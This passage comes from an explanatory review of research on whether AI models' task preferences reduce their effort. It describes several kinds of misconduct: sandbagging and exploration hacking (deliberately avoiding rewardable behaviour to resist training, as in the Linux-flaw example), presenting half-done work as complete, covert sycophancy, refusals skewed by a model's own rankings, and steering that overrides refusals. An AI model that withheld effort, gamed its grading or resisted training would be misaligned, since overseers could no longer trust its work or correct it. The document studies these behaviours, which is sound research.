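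Peng and colleagues found that training with a plain length penalty can leave a model less accurate than it was before. They started with a small reasoning model that solved 81.2 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, using 1,683 tokens per problem. Training without a length penalty raised accuracy to 85.1 percent. Training with the plain penalty cut the average answer to 421 tokens and lowered accuracy to 76.1 percent.

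The paper argues that a fixed penalty does the most harm on hard problems, which need long reasoning. Its own results fit that claim poorly, because the penalty did the most harm on the easiest set. On competition problems, the hardest set, the model trained with the penalty scored 23.3 percent, compared with 21.9 percent before training and 25.0 percent after training without a penalty.

Better designs avoid much of the loss. Peng and colleagues compared the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers, and eased the penalty on problems the model often failed. This kept accuracy on the grade-school set at 85.0 percent with 1,211 tokens. *HMPO* (2026) describes a similar rule that rewards brevity only in correct answers, because a naive penalty encourages short, wrong answers. In *FrogNano* (2026), a programming agent can use a fixed number of tokens without penalty,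 and beyond that the penalty applies only to successful runs.

All these designs rely on a grader that recognizes a correct answer. If the grader accepts half-done work as correct, the model also gets the reward for brevity. Redwood Research's essay on current models suggests that something like this happened to Claude. According to the essay, training on hard-to-check tasks may have rewarded skipping the parts most likely to fail visibly. It might also have rewarded stopping early, because of a length penalty or because a long attempt risked running out of room. This guess fits the behavior, but it comes from using the finished models, not from inspecting their training.

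Training can also reward length, which is no better a guide to effort than brevity is. Singhal, the Amazon scientist, told Nolan that human graders used to favor longer answers because they looked more thorough.

### Could a model hold out against a good grader?

In these examples, effort falls because the model can score well with less of it. A model with a strong enough aversion to a task might also hold back when doing so lowers its score. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this possibility in his "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. He proposes that if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, then with rare exceptions they can get the model to do it using existing training methods. He limits the claim to models that are not wildly superhuman.

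Carlsmith adapts an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose you don't know how to break into a certain computer, and only someone who had broken in could make a blue banana appear on its screen. A model knows how to break in, but doing so would be its least favorite thing in the world. The hypothesis predicts that you could probably train the model to make the banana appear anyway.

His main reason is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out, and the banana is an unmistakable sign of success. His main doubt is that the model may show only failed break-ins. Training would then have no success to reward, and you couldn't demonstrate one because you don't know how.

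A weaker form of the hypothesis covers only tasks that people can do. For these tasks, the developer can write good examples and train the model to imitate them, whether or not the model ever succeeds on its own. A scheming model might therefore avoid sandbagging even on tasks that people can't do, because it can't be sure which tasks those are. If it guessed wrong, people could train it on examples and perhaps change the motives it was trying to protect. Carlsmith notes that the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of training, would then be preventing the sandbagging.

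He was unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and he deliberately didn't define "can do the task" precisely, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. If the phrase means that a little training would make the model do the task, the hypothesis is true almost by definition, as one reader objected in the comments. Another reader took the phrase to mean that the model would succeed if it were actively trying.

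Alphabetizing is an easy case under either version of the hypothesis, since people can do it and a short program can check it. But the hypothesis is about what developers could train a model to do, and they may never have checked sorted lists. The hypothesis offers no reassurance about work such as philosophy, where experts may disagree about whether an argument succeeds.

### Avoiding the behavior that would earn a reward

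Redwood Research's analysis of strategic underperformance addresses the same doubt and distinguishes two ways of training a model. The first uses examples from people or other models. Suppose a model pretends to be bad at chess, and a developer trains it to imitate a grandmaster's moves. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster afterward, it probably never had that ability. Training on examples can draw out performance up to the level of the examples, as long as the model is able to copy them.

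Developers often lack good examples for a model to learn from. Modern models reason at great length before they answer, and paying people to write such reasoning would be very expensive. Human methods may also work badly for a model. Developers therefore rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own scored attempts.

Training can reinforce only behavior that a model tries, so a model can interfere by deliberately avoiding the behavior that would earn a high score. This is called exploration hacking. Redwood Research imagines a model that has discovered a secret flaw in Linux and wants to save it for later. The developer rewards the model for breaking into Linux machines, but if it never uses the flaw, it is never rewarded for doing so and the flaw stays secret. The equation from Rad and colleagues also predicts no change when every answer is bad, because p equals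 1 and the right-hand side is zero, however good the grader is.

A model can most easily withhold an action from training when it already knows the action would score well and the action looks nothing like its usual attempts. A secret password meets both conditions, because a model is very unlikely to type one by accident. Effort on sorting a word list doesn't meet the second condition. A model that usually sorts half the words will sometimes sort two-thirds of them, and if that attempt scores higher, training can build on it. Withholding effort should therefore be harder to sustain through training than withholding a secret. The exceptions are tasks with an early choice between distinct approaches, such as a long repair and a quick workaround, where a model could choose the easier one every time.

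Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests that rewarding one good attempt from a model that withholds effort could make it hold back less on other tasks, which would produce more good attempts to reward. It looks for this effect in earlier experiments on password-locked models, which researchers had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on examples of good work removed the poor performance, and the improvement usually carried over to other kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning also worked, but not fast enough to suggest that rewarded attempts were rapidly leading to more good ones.

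Deliberate resistance to training takes much more than dislike of a task. *A conceptual framework for exploration hacking* lists five requirements: the model has to know that it is in training, tend to think strategically about that, find a workable plan, act on it, and keep it up while training pushes the other way. The model need not fail outright. In one of the paper's examples, it settles for code that passes every test but is slow or hard to maintain. To an observer, that would look just like the shortcuts that weak grading produces.

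### Experiments on resistance to training

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resist training and then tried to train the resistance away. They taught Qwen3-14B, an open model, to do badly on one kind of task, then rewarded it for doing well to see whether the ability came back. A 2025 workshop paper, *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, had already reported successful resistance in the same model.

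How long the model kept underperforming during training depended heavily on how deeply the habit had been instilled. When the model had only been instructed to underperform, it regained its normal level on a programming benchmark within 100 training steps, but when it had been trained to underperform, its performance stayed low for more than 500. On a second benchmark, researchers taught the model to write faulty code only when the task mentioned a tool that safety testers use. The model's resistance to later training collapsed if it had received 40 steps of this teaching and held if it had received 180.

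Consistency also helped a model resist training. On a multiple-choice test with four options, one version of the model tried to pick any wrong answer and another always tried to pick the shortest answer. Rewarding correct answers raised the first version's accuracy from 25 percent to over 50 percent but didn't change the second's, although the second followed its rule less reliably. This happened because the training method compares scores within a group of attempts. If all the attempts give the same answer, they get the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce.

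Finer scoring made it harder for a model to resist training. When a problem had many tests, attempts passed different ones and got different scores, so training could reinforce the higher-scoring attempts. Scoring an alphabetized list by the number of correctly placed words would have the same effect. How a model expects to be graded can affect its effort even without further training. In *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, the model began a long repair in 41 of 100 runs when told it would get partial credit, and in 1 of 100 when told grading was all or nothing.

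Even the most resistant programming model returned to normal after about 100 steps of training to imitate good solutions from a smaller model, as Redwood Research's analysis would predict.

Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in leading models that nobody had trained to do it. When the prompt told the models only that they were in training, most answered honestly or withheld knowledge that seemed dangerous. When the prompt also supplied a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points. Jang and colleagues concluded that current models are capable of exploration hacking but not inclined to do it.

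One result fits that conclusion poorly. In a version where models learned about their training by reading files, a judge model classified 17.9 percent of responses as exploration hacking even when the files gave the least information. But the scenario gave the models a reason to hide dangerous abilities, so the result is little evidence of whether a model would do the same to avoid a dull task.

### Does helpfulness training swamp weak preferences?

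Developers train assistants intensively to do what users ask, so a skeptic can reasonably argue that a slight preference for explaining over alphabetizing would never survive training. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, underperformance that came from an instruction or a little training disappeared quickly, which offers some support for this view. A mild preference is probably more like those cases than like underperformance deliberately trained over 180 steps.

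Wang and colleagues found in choice experiments that task preferences survive in finished models. As the skeptic argues, training could still remove the effect of those preferences on effort, without changing which tasks models choose. Most training tasks offer no alternative, so a model can lose points for writing a bad list but not for being ready to choose another task.

The reply is weaker where it relies on helpfulness training to make up for poor grading, because in practice the same kinds of grader decide what counts as helpful. A Redwood Research essay reports that character training and similar techniques have not stopped models from presenting unfinished work as complete. That problem should be rare if the habit of finishing tasks like sorting lists and writing programs carried over fully to everything else. But the essay attributes the problem to grading, so it is evidence that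 training can fail to produce effort, not that preferences cause the failure.

In the worked example, a preference can affect effort most near the break-even point. If the grader catches 10 percent of half-done lists, full and half-done work both score 0.90, and training does not change the model's existing habits. At 11 percent, full effort scores only 0.01 higher, and training may end before it has removed a reluctance to sort. At 50 percent, full effort scores 0.40 higher, and a weak preference should disappear quickly.

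### When theory predicts selective effort

Weak checking and a length penalty are enough to produce selective effort. It should appear wherever the expected penalty for half-done work is smaller than the extra length penalty for doing the work in full, whether or not the model has a preference against the task.

The third condition for preference to be the cause is that training left some link between the model's choices and its effort. Suppose two tasks are equally long and equally well checked, and the model prefers one to the other. It should work hard on both if the checks in training were strong, and skimp on both if they were very weak. A preference could explain a difference in effort only if the checks fell between these extremes, or if the tasks were so unlike anything in training that scoring never shaped the model's effort on them.

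## Choice experiments on which tasks models prefer

Task preferences can lower a model's effort only if the model has them. To test this, researchers have the model choose between two tasks, and repeat this with hundreds or thousands of pairs. They need that many because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may choose differently if given the same pair again.

### From choices to utilities

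A common way to summarize such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each task i a utility u_i. It assumes that the chance of choosing task i over task j depends only on the gap between their utilities:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

A computer then finds the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. Wang and colleagues convert them to Elo points, the scale that chess federations use to rate players. One unit of utility is about 174 points, and a lead of D points gives

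P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Lead in Elo points | Chance of choosing the higher-rated task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |

For a lead of 600 points, 10^(−1.5) is about 0.032, so the chance is 1/1.032, or 97 percent.

Many models also favor whichever task comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second. Researchers randomize the order so that this position bias doesn't favor any particular task, and some add a term for it to the equation. Suppose a model picks an explanation over a sorting job 90 percent of the time when the explanation comes first, and 50 percent of the time when it comes second. Those rates correspond to leads for the explanation of 382 points and 0. The average, 191 points, is the model's preference for the explanation, and coming first adds another 191. Without position bias, the model would pick the explanation 75 percent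 of the time.

Position bias can be far larger than this. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between occupational tasks, the first option had a 964-point advantage, equivalent to odds of 257 to 1. On the same tasks, the bias averaged 101 points for models that could reason before answering and 417 points for models that could not.

The main alternative to Bradley-Terry is the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each task as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, as if the model's valuation varied from one choice to the next:

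P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/√(σ_i² + σ_j²))

Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart, the model picks the task with the higher mean 92 percent of the time when both spreads are 0.5, and 64 percent of the time when both are 2.

Both formulas are decades old, but fitting utilities to the choices of language models goes back to *Utility Engineering* (2025) by Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues, who used the Thurstonian version. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. These were stated preferences, since the outcomes were hypothetical.

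### Tedious and creative work

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all three experiments, the model wrote its choice on the first line and then had to start the chosen task, so the experiments measured revealed preferences.

The first experiment is the most relevant to shirking. Each model chose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, inventing joke expansions for acronyms such as NASA, and writing metaphors). For most tasks, the short version had between 5 and 80 items. Each model made 900 choices.

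A model might favor short tasks of every kind, for example because training penalized long answers. To account for this, Wang and colleagues compared how strongly each model preferred the short version of tedious tasks and of creative tasks, at similar output lengths. The two preferences should be about equally strong if a model's choices depend only on length. For most models, the preference was stronger for tedious tasks, which they call tedium aversion.

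Tedium aversion rose with capability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation was 0.83, and the more capable models were more likely to choose short tedious tasks and long creative ones. Among the nine models without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58 (p = 0.10), and the rank correlation was only 0.28. The trend is fairly convincing for reasoning models and weak for the others, though both groups are small.

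The models may have been avoiding visible mistakes rather than tedium itself. The three tedious tasks have right answers, unlike the creative ones. A list of 160 words offers twice as many chances to make a visible mistake as a list of 80, whereas jokes about an acronym can hardly be wrong, however many the model writes. Training that penalized visible mistakes could therefore lead a model to choose the shorter word list. The experiment didn't include dull tasks without right answers or interesting tasks with them, either of which could separate the two explanations.

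### Questions and occupations

In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora, 20 from each of nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 questions in a tenth category, which they call leisure. For these, they let the models write on any topic and had another model invent a question that might have prompted each piece. For example, an essay about fungi became a casual question about why scientists find fungi so special.

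Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's favorite and least favorite categories was typically more than 600 points. The models' rankings of the categories were surprisingly similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.79.

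A model that prefers leisure isn't necessarily avoiding work. The researchers built the leisure questions from text that models readily produce, so a model may choose them because it can easily produce a likely answer. When the models wrote freely, a labeling model classified 84 percent of their 400 essays as contemplative in tone.

Wang and colleagues also used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate which features of a question made models choose or avoid it. The figures below compare questions that strongly show a feature with those that show little or none of it.

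| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Explicit obscenity | −463 |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 |
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 |

The second row shows what they call covert sycophancy, in which the models avoided questions whose honest answers would displease the person asking when they were given an alternative. These estimates depend on how each model labeled the questions, and the models agreed only moderately on the labels.

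The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The models tended to prefer work from professional, scientific and technical services and to avoid work from real estate, retail and finance. The models agreed with each other less than they had about questions, and the median rank correlation between their orderings of the nine sectors was 0.53. An aversion to real estate has no obvious origin in training, and the researchers count it among the preferences that no developer seems to have intended. They could not test where any of the preferences came from because they had no access to the models before assistant training.

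To save money, the researchers cut off each response to an occupational task after 300 tokens, or about two paragraphs. The limit wasn't visible to the models, so it probably didn't affect what they chose. But with responses cut short, the experiment can't show whether a model would have finished the task, or how well. The sector labels are another limitation, because real estate tasks may differ from scientific ones in length, clarity or the files they need, and models may respond to those differences rather than to the occupation.

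A model's choices are incoherent if it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. On the Quora questions, the more capable models produced fewer such cycles and had stronger preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. The evidence from occupational tasks is weaker. After Wang and colleagues excluded seven models with strong position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25, which chance could easily explain.

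The researchers also gave each model some "free time" with a terminal and web access. The more capable models made more tool calls, which the researchers interpret as greater effort on activities the models chose themselves. The difference could also reflect ability, since several of the weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic has reported its models' task preferences in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model's strongest preference was to avoid harmful tasks. It weakly preferred easier tasks and tasks that let it write whatever it liked, and the subject of a task made no measurable difference.

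The tests have since become much larger, and in April 2026 Anthropic used 3,600 synthetic tasks to test Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the strongest predictors of choice in all the models tested were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. They were also the first to show a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning that the model favored complex tasks with room to explore.

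Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two tests. In the first, Anthropic writes families of tasks that differ in one respect, such as difficulty, and counts how often the model chooses each version over a fixed set of other tasks. In the second, the model chooses between two tasks at a time, drawn from 3,640 realistic tasks over 50 rounds, and Anthropic calculates an Elo rating for every task. The first test gives better evidence of what drives a choice, because harder tasks in a large mixed collection may also be more interesting.

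Anthropic ran the same two tests in September 2026 for the joint system card of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It reports the first test's results as slopes, which measure how much the model's preference changes with each step up in difficulty, harm or another property.

| Model | Harm and benefit | Difficulty | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Strong aversion to harmful tasks | Weak preference for easier tasks | Weak preference for free choice |
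| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Helpfulness and harmlessness among the best predictors of choice | Highest correlation of the models tested | First significant positive correlation |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Prefers beneficial tasks, avoids harmful ones | Prefers middling difficulty, with no clear preference between the hardest and easiest tasks | Strong preference for control over the outcome |
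| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Prefers beneficial tasks, avoids harmful ones | Slight preference for harder tasks, though not the very hardest | Preference for control over the outcome and, slightly, over the method |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, found "few surprises" in the welfare assessment in their system card (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

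Models' aversion to harmful tasks is the most consistent result, but it matters least for selective effort. In Anthropic's September card, the 20 lowest-rated tasks for each of the five recent models compared are things like sabotage, harassment and propaganda. A model may well refuse these openly, and most people would want it to. The lists contain no dull but legitimate office work, so they don't show where such work ranks.

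Preferences about difficulty are more relevant to everyday tasks, but they vary between Claude models. Claude Mythos 5 preferred the hardest versions of tasks to the easiest, while Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest. A preference measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor's preferences, even when both come from the same company.

The results are more consistent for what Anthropic calls generativity, the degree to which a task asks the model to invent something rather than reproduce existing knowledge. For Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, preference kept rising up to the most inventive tasks. This fits the tedium experiment, in which the more capable reasoning models chose longer creative tasks and shorter tedious ones.

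### A direction inside the model that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it chooses between tasks, which its choices alone can't show. They examined the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

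First they had each model choose between pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000 tasks and fitted a utility to every task, following Mazeika and colleagues. Then they read the model's activations at the end of each task prompt, when it had seen the task but not yet begun to answer. Finally they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the utility from the activations:

predicted utility = w·x + b

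In this formula, x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the predicted utility is higher the further the activations lie along it.

The probe's predictions on unseen tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe could achieve this by recognizing topics, for instance by learning that the model tends to choose mathematics tasks. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining one. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The probes also predicted the utilities better than similar probes trained on the output of a separate program that encodes the content of a text but makes no choices.

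The next experiment changed the model's preferences through prompts to test whether the probe's scores would change too. With a prompt that described the model as adoring cheese, for example, tasks involving cheese scored higher. Across such prompts, the probe's scores correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95.

A more demanding test had Gemma play different characters, or personas. When Gemma played its normal role as an assistant, scores based on its activations were 4.52 points higher on average for harmless responses than for harmful ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful responses scored 1.15 points higher. The comparison program, which had access to the same instructions, still scored harmless responses higher.

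The direction also affects which task the model chooses. Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other, a technique called steering. Gemma picked the task with the added direction about 1 percent of the time at one end of the range of strengths and about 99 percent at the other. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. They report this result for Gemma only.

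The choices are unlikely to be noise, because a probe on the model's activations predicts them and steering along the probe's direction can change them. But the same probe scores true statements higher than false ones, and steering along its direction can override the model's refusals of harmful requests. The direction may therefore represent something broader than liking a task, such as whether an option is good or fits the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues steered which task the model chose, not how carefully it then worked.

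### Could the choices be artifacts of wording?

Several results give reason to doubt that these preferences are stable. The position of the options alone can outweigh them, a sentence about cheese can change them, and a model playing an evil character has different preferences. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also rated some of the same 12 tasks clearly differently when they answered freely than when they filled in a fixed form, although the tasks they favored and those they avoided stayed the same. Yamin and colleagues (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, found only moderate coherence in the revealed preferences of language models.

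Wang and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment, so they can't rule out that another template would give different results. But the template is the same for both options, so it can't by itself make a model prefer one of them. In the tedium experiment, the tasks were also the same and differed only in the number of items.

The Quora experiment is more open to confounding, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest. The researchers told it to imitate the blunt, messy style of real Quora users, but the models might still have found its questions familiar. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, which could have favored the generated ones.

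Agreement between models is a second reason to think that wording doesn't fully explain their choices. Anthropic found a rank agreement of 0.88 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 across its tasks. Of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 avoided most, at least 80 percent were in the bottom tenth for each of the other models Anthropic evaluated. Random reactions to wording would not produce this much agreement. But models with similar training could react to wording in the same way, so agreement between models from different companies is stronger evidence.

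Models may also choose differently because they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempts to detect this from its models' activations. In 43 percent of the safety-audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how the awareness changes behavior.

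Wang and colleagues reply that their tests have no obvious right answer. That is convincing for a choice between 40 and 80 Roman numerals, but much less so when one option is a harassment campaign, because any model can predict which choice its developer hopes to see.

The most reasonable reading is that models have stable preferences within a given setting, such as acting as an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. This is enough to meet the definition of a task preference, but anyone who wants to link preferences to effort needs to measure both in the same setting, with the same system instructions and answer format. Otherwise, they may compare a model's work with preferences it doesn't show in that setting.

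### From choosing a task to doing it

Fitted utilities have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every utility leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a model dislikes the lowest-ranked task or just likes it less than the others. In the equation for the clerk, effort depends on how much the clerk dislikes the task, d, not on how the task compares with another. Including an option to do nothing, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, provides a reference point, but we still can't tell how much a given drop in utility would reduce effort.

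A lopsided choice also doesn't prove a strong preference. Someone who likes tea very slightly more than coffee may order tea 97 times out of 100, but would drink coffee without complaint if the tea ran out. A 600-point gap shows that a model chooses one task consistently, but not how far it would go to avoid the other. Choices in which the model gives up nothing by picking either task can't measure that.

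The models in the tedium experiment completed the lists they chose, and researchers could score those lists for accuracy. But comparing the scores would be misleading, because each model did only the tasks it had picked. A model that usually avoids long sorting jobs might choose one only when the words look easy, which would make it seem better at sorting than it is. To measure how well a model does a task it would rather avoid, researchers would need to give it that task with no alternative and grade the result.

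## Experiments that change who benefits from good work

If a model explains a concept well but alphabetizes a list badly, the list may have been harder. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing who benefits from good work. For example, a model might write an essay on the same topic twice, once to win money for a charity it ranks highly and once for a charity it ranks low. The task is equally hard both times, so difficulty wouldn't explain a consistent difference in quality.

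### Answering questions for a cause

In February 2026, Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an experiment of this kind on five models from two companies. They picked 72 entities of one type that a user might donate to and had each model choose between the two in every possible pair. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. For every model, this list agreed closely with the ranking from its pairwise choices, with a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92.

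The researchers asked the models which entity has the most positive impact on the world. A model could make that judgment without wanting anything. The researchers then tested the models' behavior in separate conversations, so a model could not be acting out a ranking it had just given.

When a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to donate to, the advice closely followed the preference rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This result is less impressive because asking which entity does the most good is nearly the same as asking which one to give to.

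The models also refused to give this advice more often when they ranked the entities low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When three of the models refused to choose between high-ranked entities, they nearly always said the decision was personal. With low-ranked entities, they gave that reason only 51 to 61 percent of the time and more often said they had to stay neutral. A user who got such a refusal would have no way of knowing that the model's ranking had made it more likely.

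Slama and colleagues measured the quality of work with BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the prize to one of the 72 entities if the answer was correct. The table gives the correlation between a model's preference for an entity and its accuracy when that entity stood to benefit.

| Model | Main set (9,427 questions) | Second set (3,270 questions) |
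|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Models B and C did better for entities they preferred. Model D did worse for the entities it preferred, although only the result on the second set met the study's threshold for significance. The other two models showed no clear relationship between preference and performance.

The correlation of 0.64 measures how steadily accuracy rises along the ranking, not how much it rises. Model C answered 88.9 percent of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5 percent for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. Such a small difference was detectable only because there were so many questions. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence.

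Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks in which the models could run programs and search the web. These were 53 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Each model worked on behalf of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities, and none did significantly better for its favorites. The researchers warn that they had too few runs to detect a small effect. They had also picked hacking challenges that models usually solve, which left little room for improvement.

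The reading test gave the models little opportunity to slack because the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum and asked for a one-word answer without an explanation.

In early trials, the models also refused so often that the researchers couldn't interpret the accuracy figures. They solved this by making each answer begin with a statement of compliance. When they removed that opening for 500 of the questions, Model C refused more often when working on behalf of entities it ranked low, and Model D refused more often when working on behalf of those it ranked high. Some of the effect of preference may therefore have appeared as refusals, which the accuracy figures leave out.

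The paper acknowledges that these behaviors may not meet the definition of sandbagging, since the study didn't look for hidden aims or strategic concealment. In the summary on the Institute's website, Slama and colleagues write that sandbagging "is not directly measured here."

### Writing for a cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, chose four tasks on which a model can vary its effort. They had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, write persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and postmortems of technical incidents, and translate passages from Chinese into English.

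They first measured each model's preferences within four groups of outcomes. Three groups concerned saving lives, with options that differed in the number saved and in religion, nationality or animal species. The fourth consisted of political policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94 percent.

Next, the researchers told the model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. For example, the sponsor might pay to save 60 giant pandas if the model's essay in favor of bike lanes won. Each model wrote two texts on the same topic, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. With 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and group of outcomes, there were 8,400 pairs of texts in total.

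Three other models judged which text in each pair was better, without knowing what either text would have funded. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If preferences motivated the models that wrote the texts, those written for preferred outcomes should have won well over half the time.

A result near 50 percent could also mean that the judges can't detect effort, or that models can't vary it on these tasks. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made three further comparisons. In the first, half of the prompts ended with an appeal to take the greatest possible care. The second compared prompts that called the model a "world-class" writer or translator with prompts that called it only a "skilled" one. The third compared a harmful cause, such as funding bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, with a competition that funded nothing.

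| Text whose wins are counted | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the preferred outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Written after an appeal to try hard | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| Written in a "world-class" role | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Written for a harmful cause | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

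The result for preferred outcomes was 51.2 percent, which is no better than chance (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent). Preferred outcomes showed no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal to try hard produced a reliable benefit in 25 of them.

In Elo points, the appeal for more care was worth a lead of about 208, the "world-class" role 79 and the preferred outcome 8. The top of the confidence interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6 percent, corresponds to only 25 points. If the models' rankings affected the quality of their writing at all, the effect was probably no more than about an eighth of the appeal's.

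These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the result for preferred outcomes to within about half a point of 50 percent.

Measurements of the texts match the judges' assessments. After the appeal to try hard, essays were 17 words longer on average and postmortems 66 words longer. When a preferred outcome was at stake, the differences were 0.3 and 1.6 words. Zhou and Ackerman tracked 59 text features across the four tasks, including vocabulary and depth of argument. The appeal moved 88 percent of them in the direction the judges favored, while the preferred outcome moved 53 percent that way, about what chance would produce.

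### Other explanations for the missing effect

The models probably weren't already doing their best for the less preferred outcomes, so a better cause could have improved the work. The appeal to try hard improved even writing that already served a good cause, a treatment at a children's hospital. Zhou and Ackerman also compared texts written for highly ranked outcomes with texts that had lost to ones written with the appeal. The texts for highly ranked outcomes won 48.6 percent of the time, so the models had room to improve but didn't.

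Larger stakes did not clearly improve the work. If the stakes had just been too small to matter, the preferred side should have won more often as the gap between the two utilities grew. After adjusting for model, task and type of outcome, the odds of winning rose by 3 percent for each unit of utility, but the confidence interval ran from a 7 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The largest promises, such as saving 1,000 people, did not lead to better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

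Among the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, however, the preferred side won 57.3 percent of the time, which hints at an effect. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the same study, traces this entirely to political policies. The models apparently wrote worse for policies they ranked very low, and no better for policies they favored than when the prompt named no outcome. For most of the models, the lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty. This looks more like the drop in quality for harmful causes than an improvement for good ones.

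The models also wrote without reasoning first in the main experiment, so they may not have had a chance to consider what was at stake. The researchers turned reasoning on for the essays and again found no benefit, but they didn't do this for the other three tasks, so the question remains open for those.

Standard tests produced the same result but add little evidence. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the models solved 57.7 percent of problems for preferred outcomes, 59.5 percent for dispreferred ones and 57.3 percent with no incentive. But according to the blog post, a strongly worded appeal to try hard didn't raise scores on this benchmark either. If models don't improve when asked to, the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting the influence of their preferences.

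A reader of the post objected that models can probably tell the competition is fake. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. This only partly answers the objection, because a model could react to a mention of bioweapons without believing that its essay would fund any, whereas responding to a promised benefit seems more likely to depend on belief. The reply's stronger point is that when the models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often appeared to take the scenario at face value.

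### Harmful causes and malicious users

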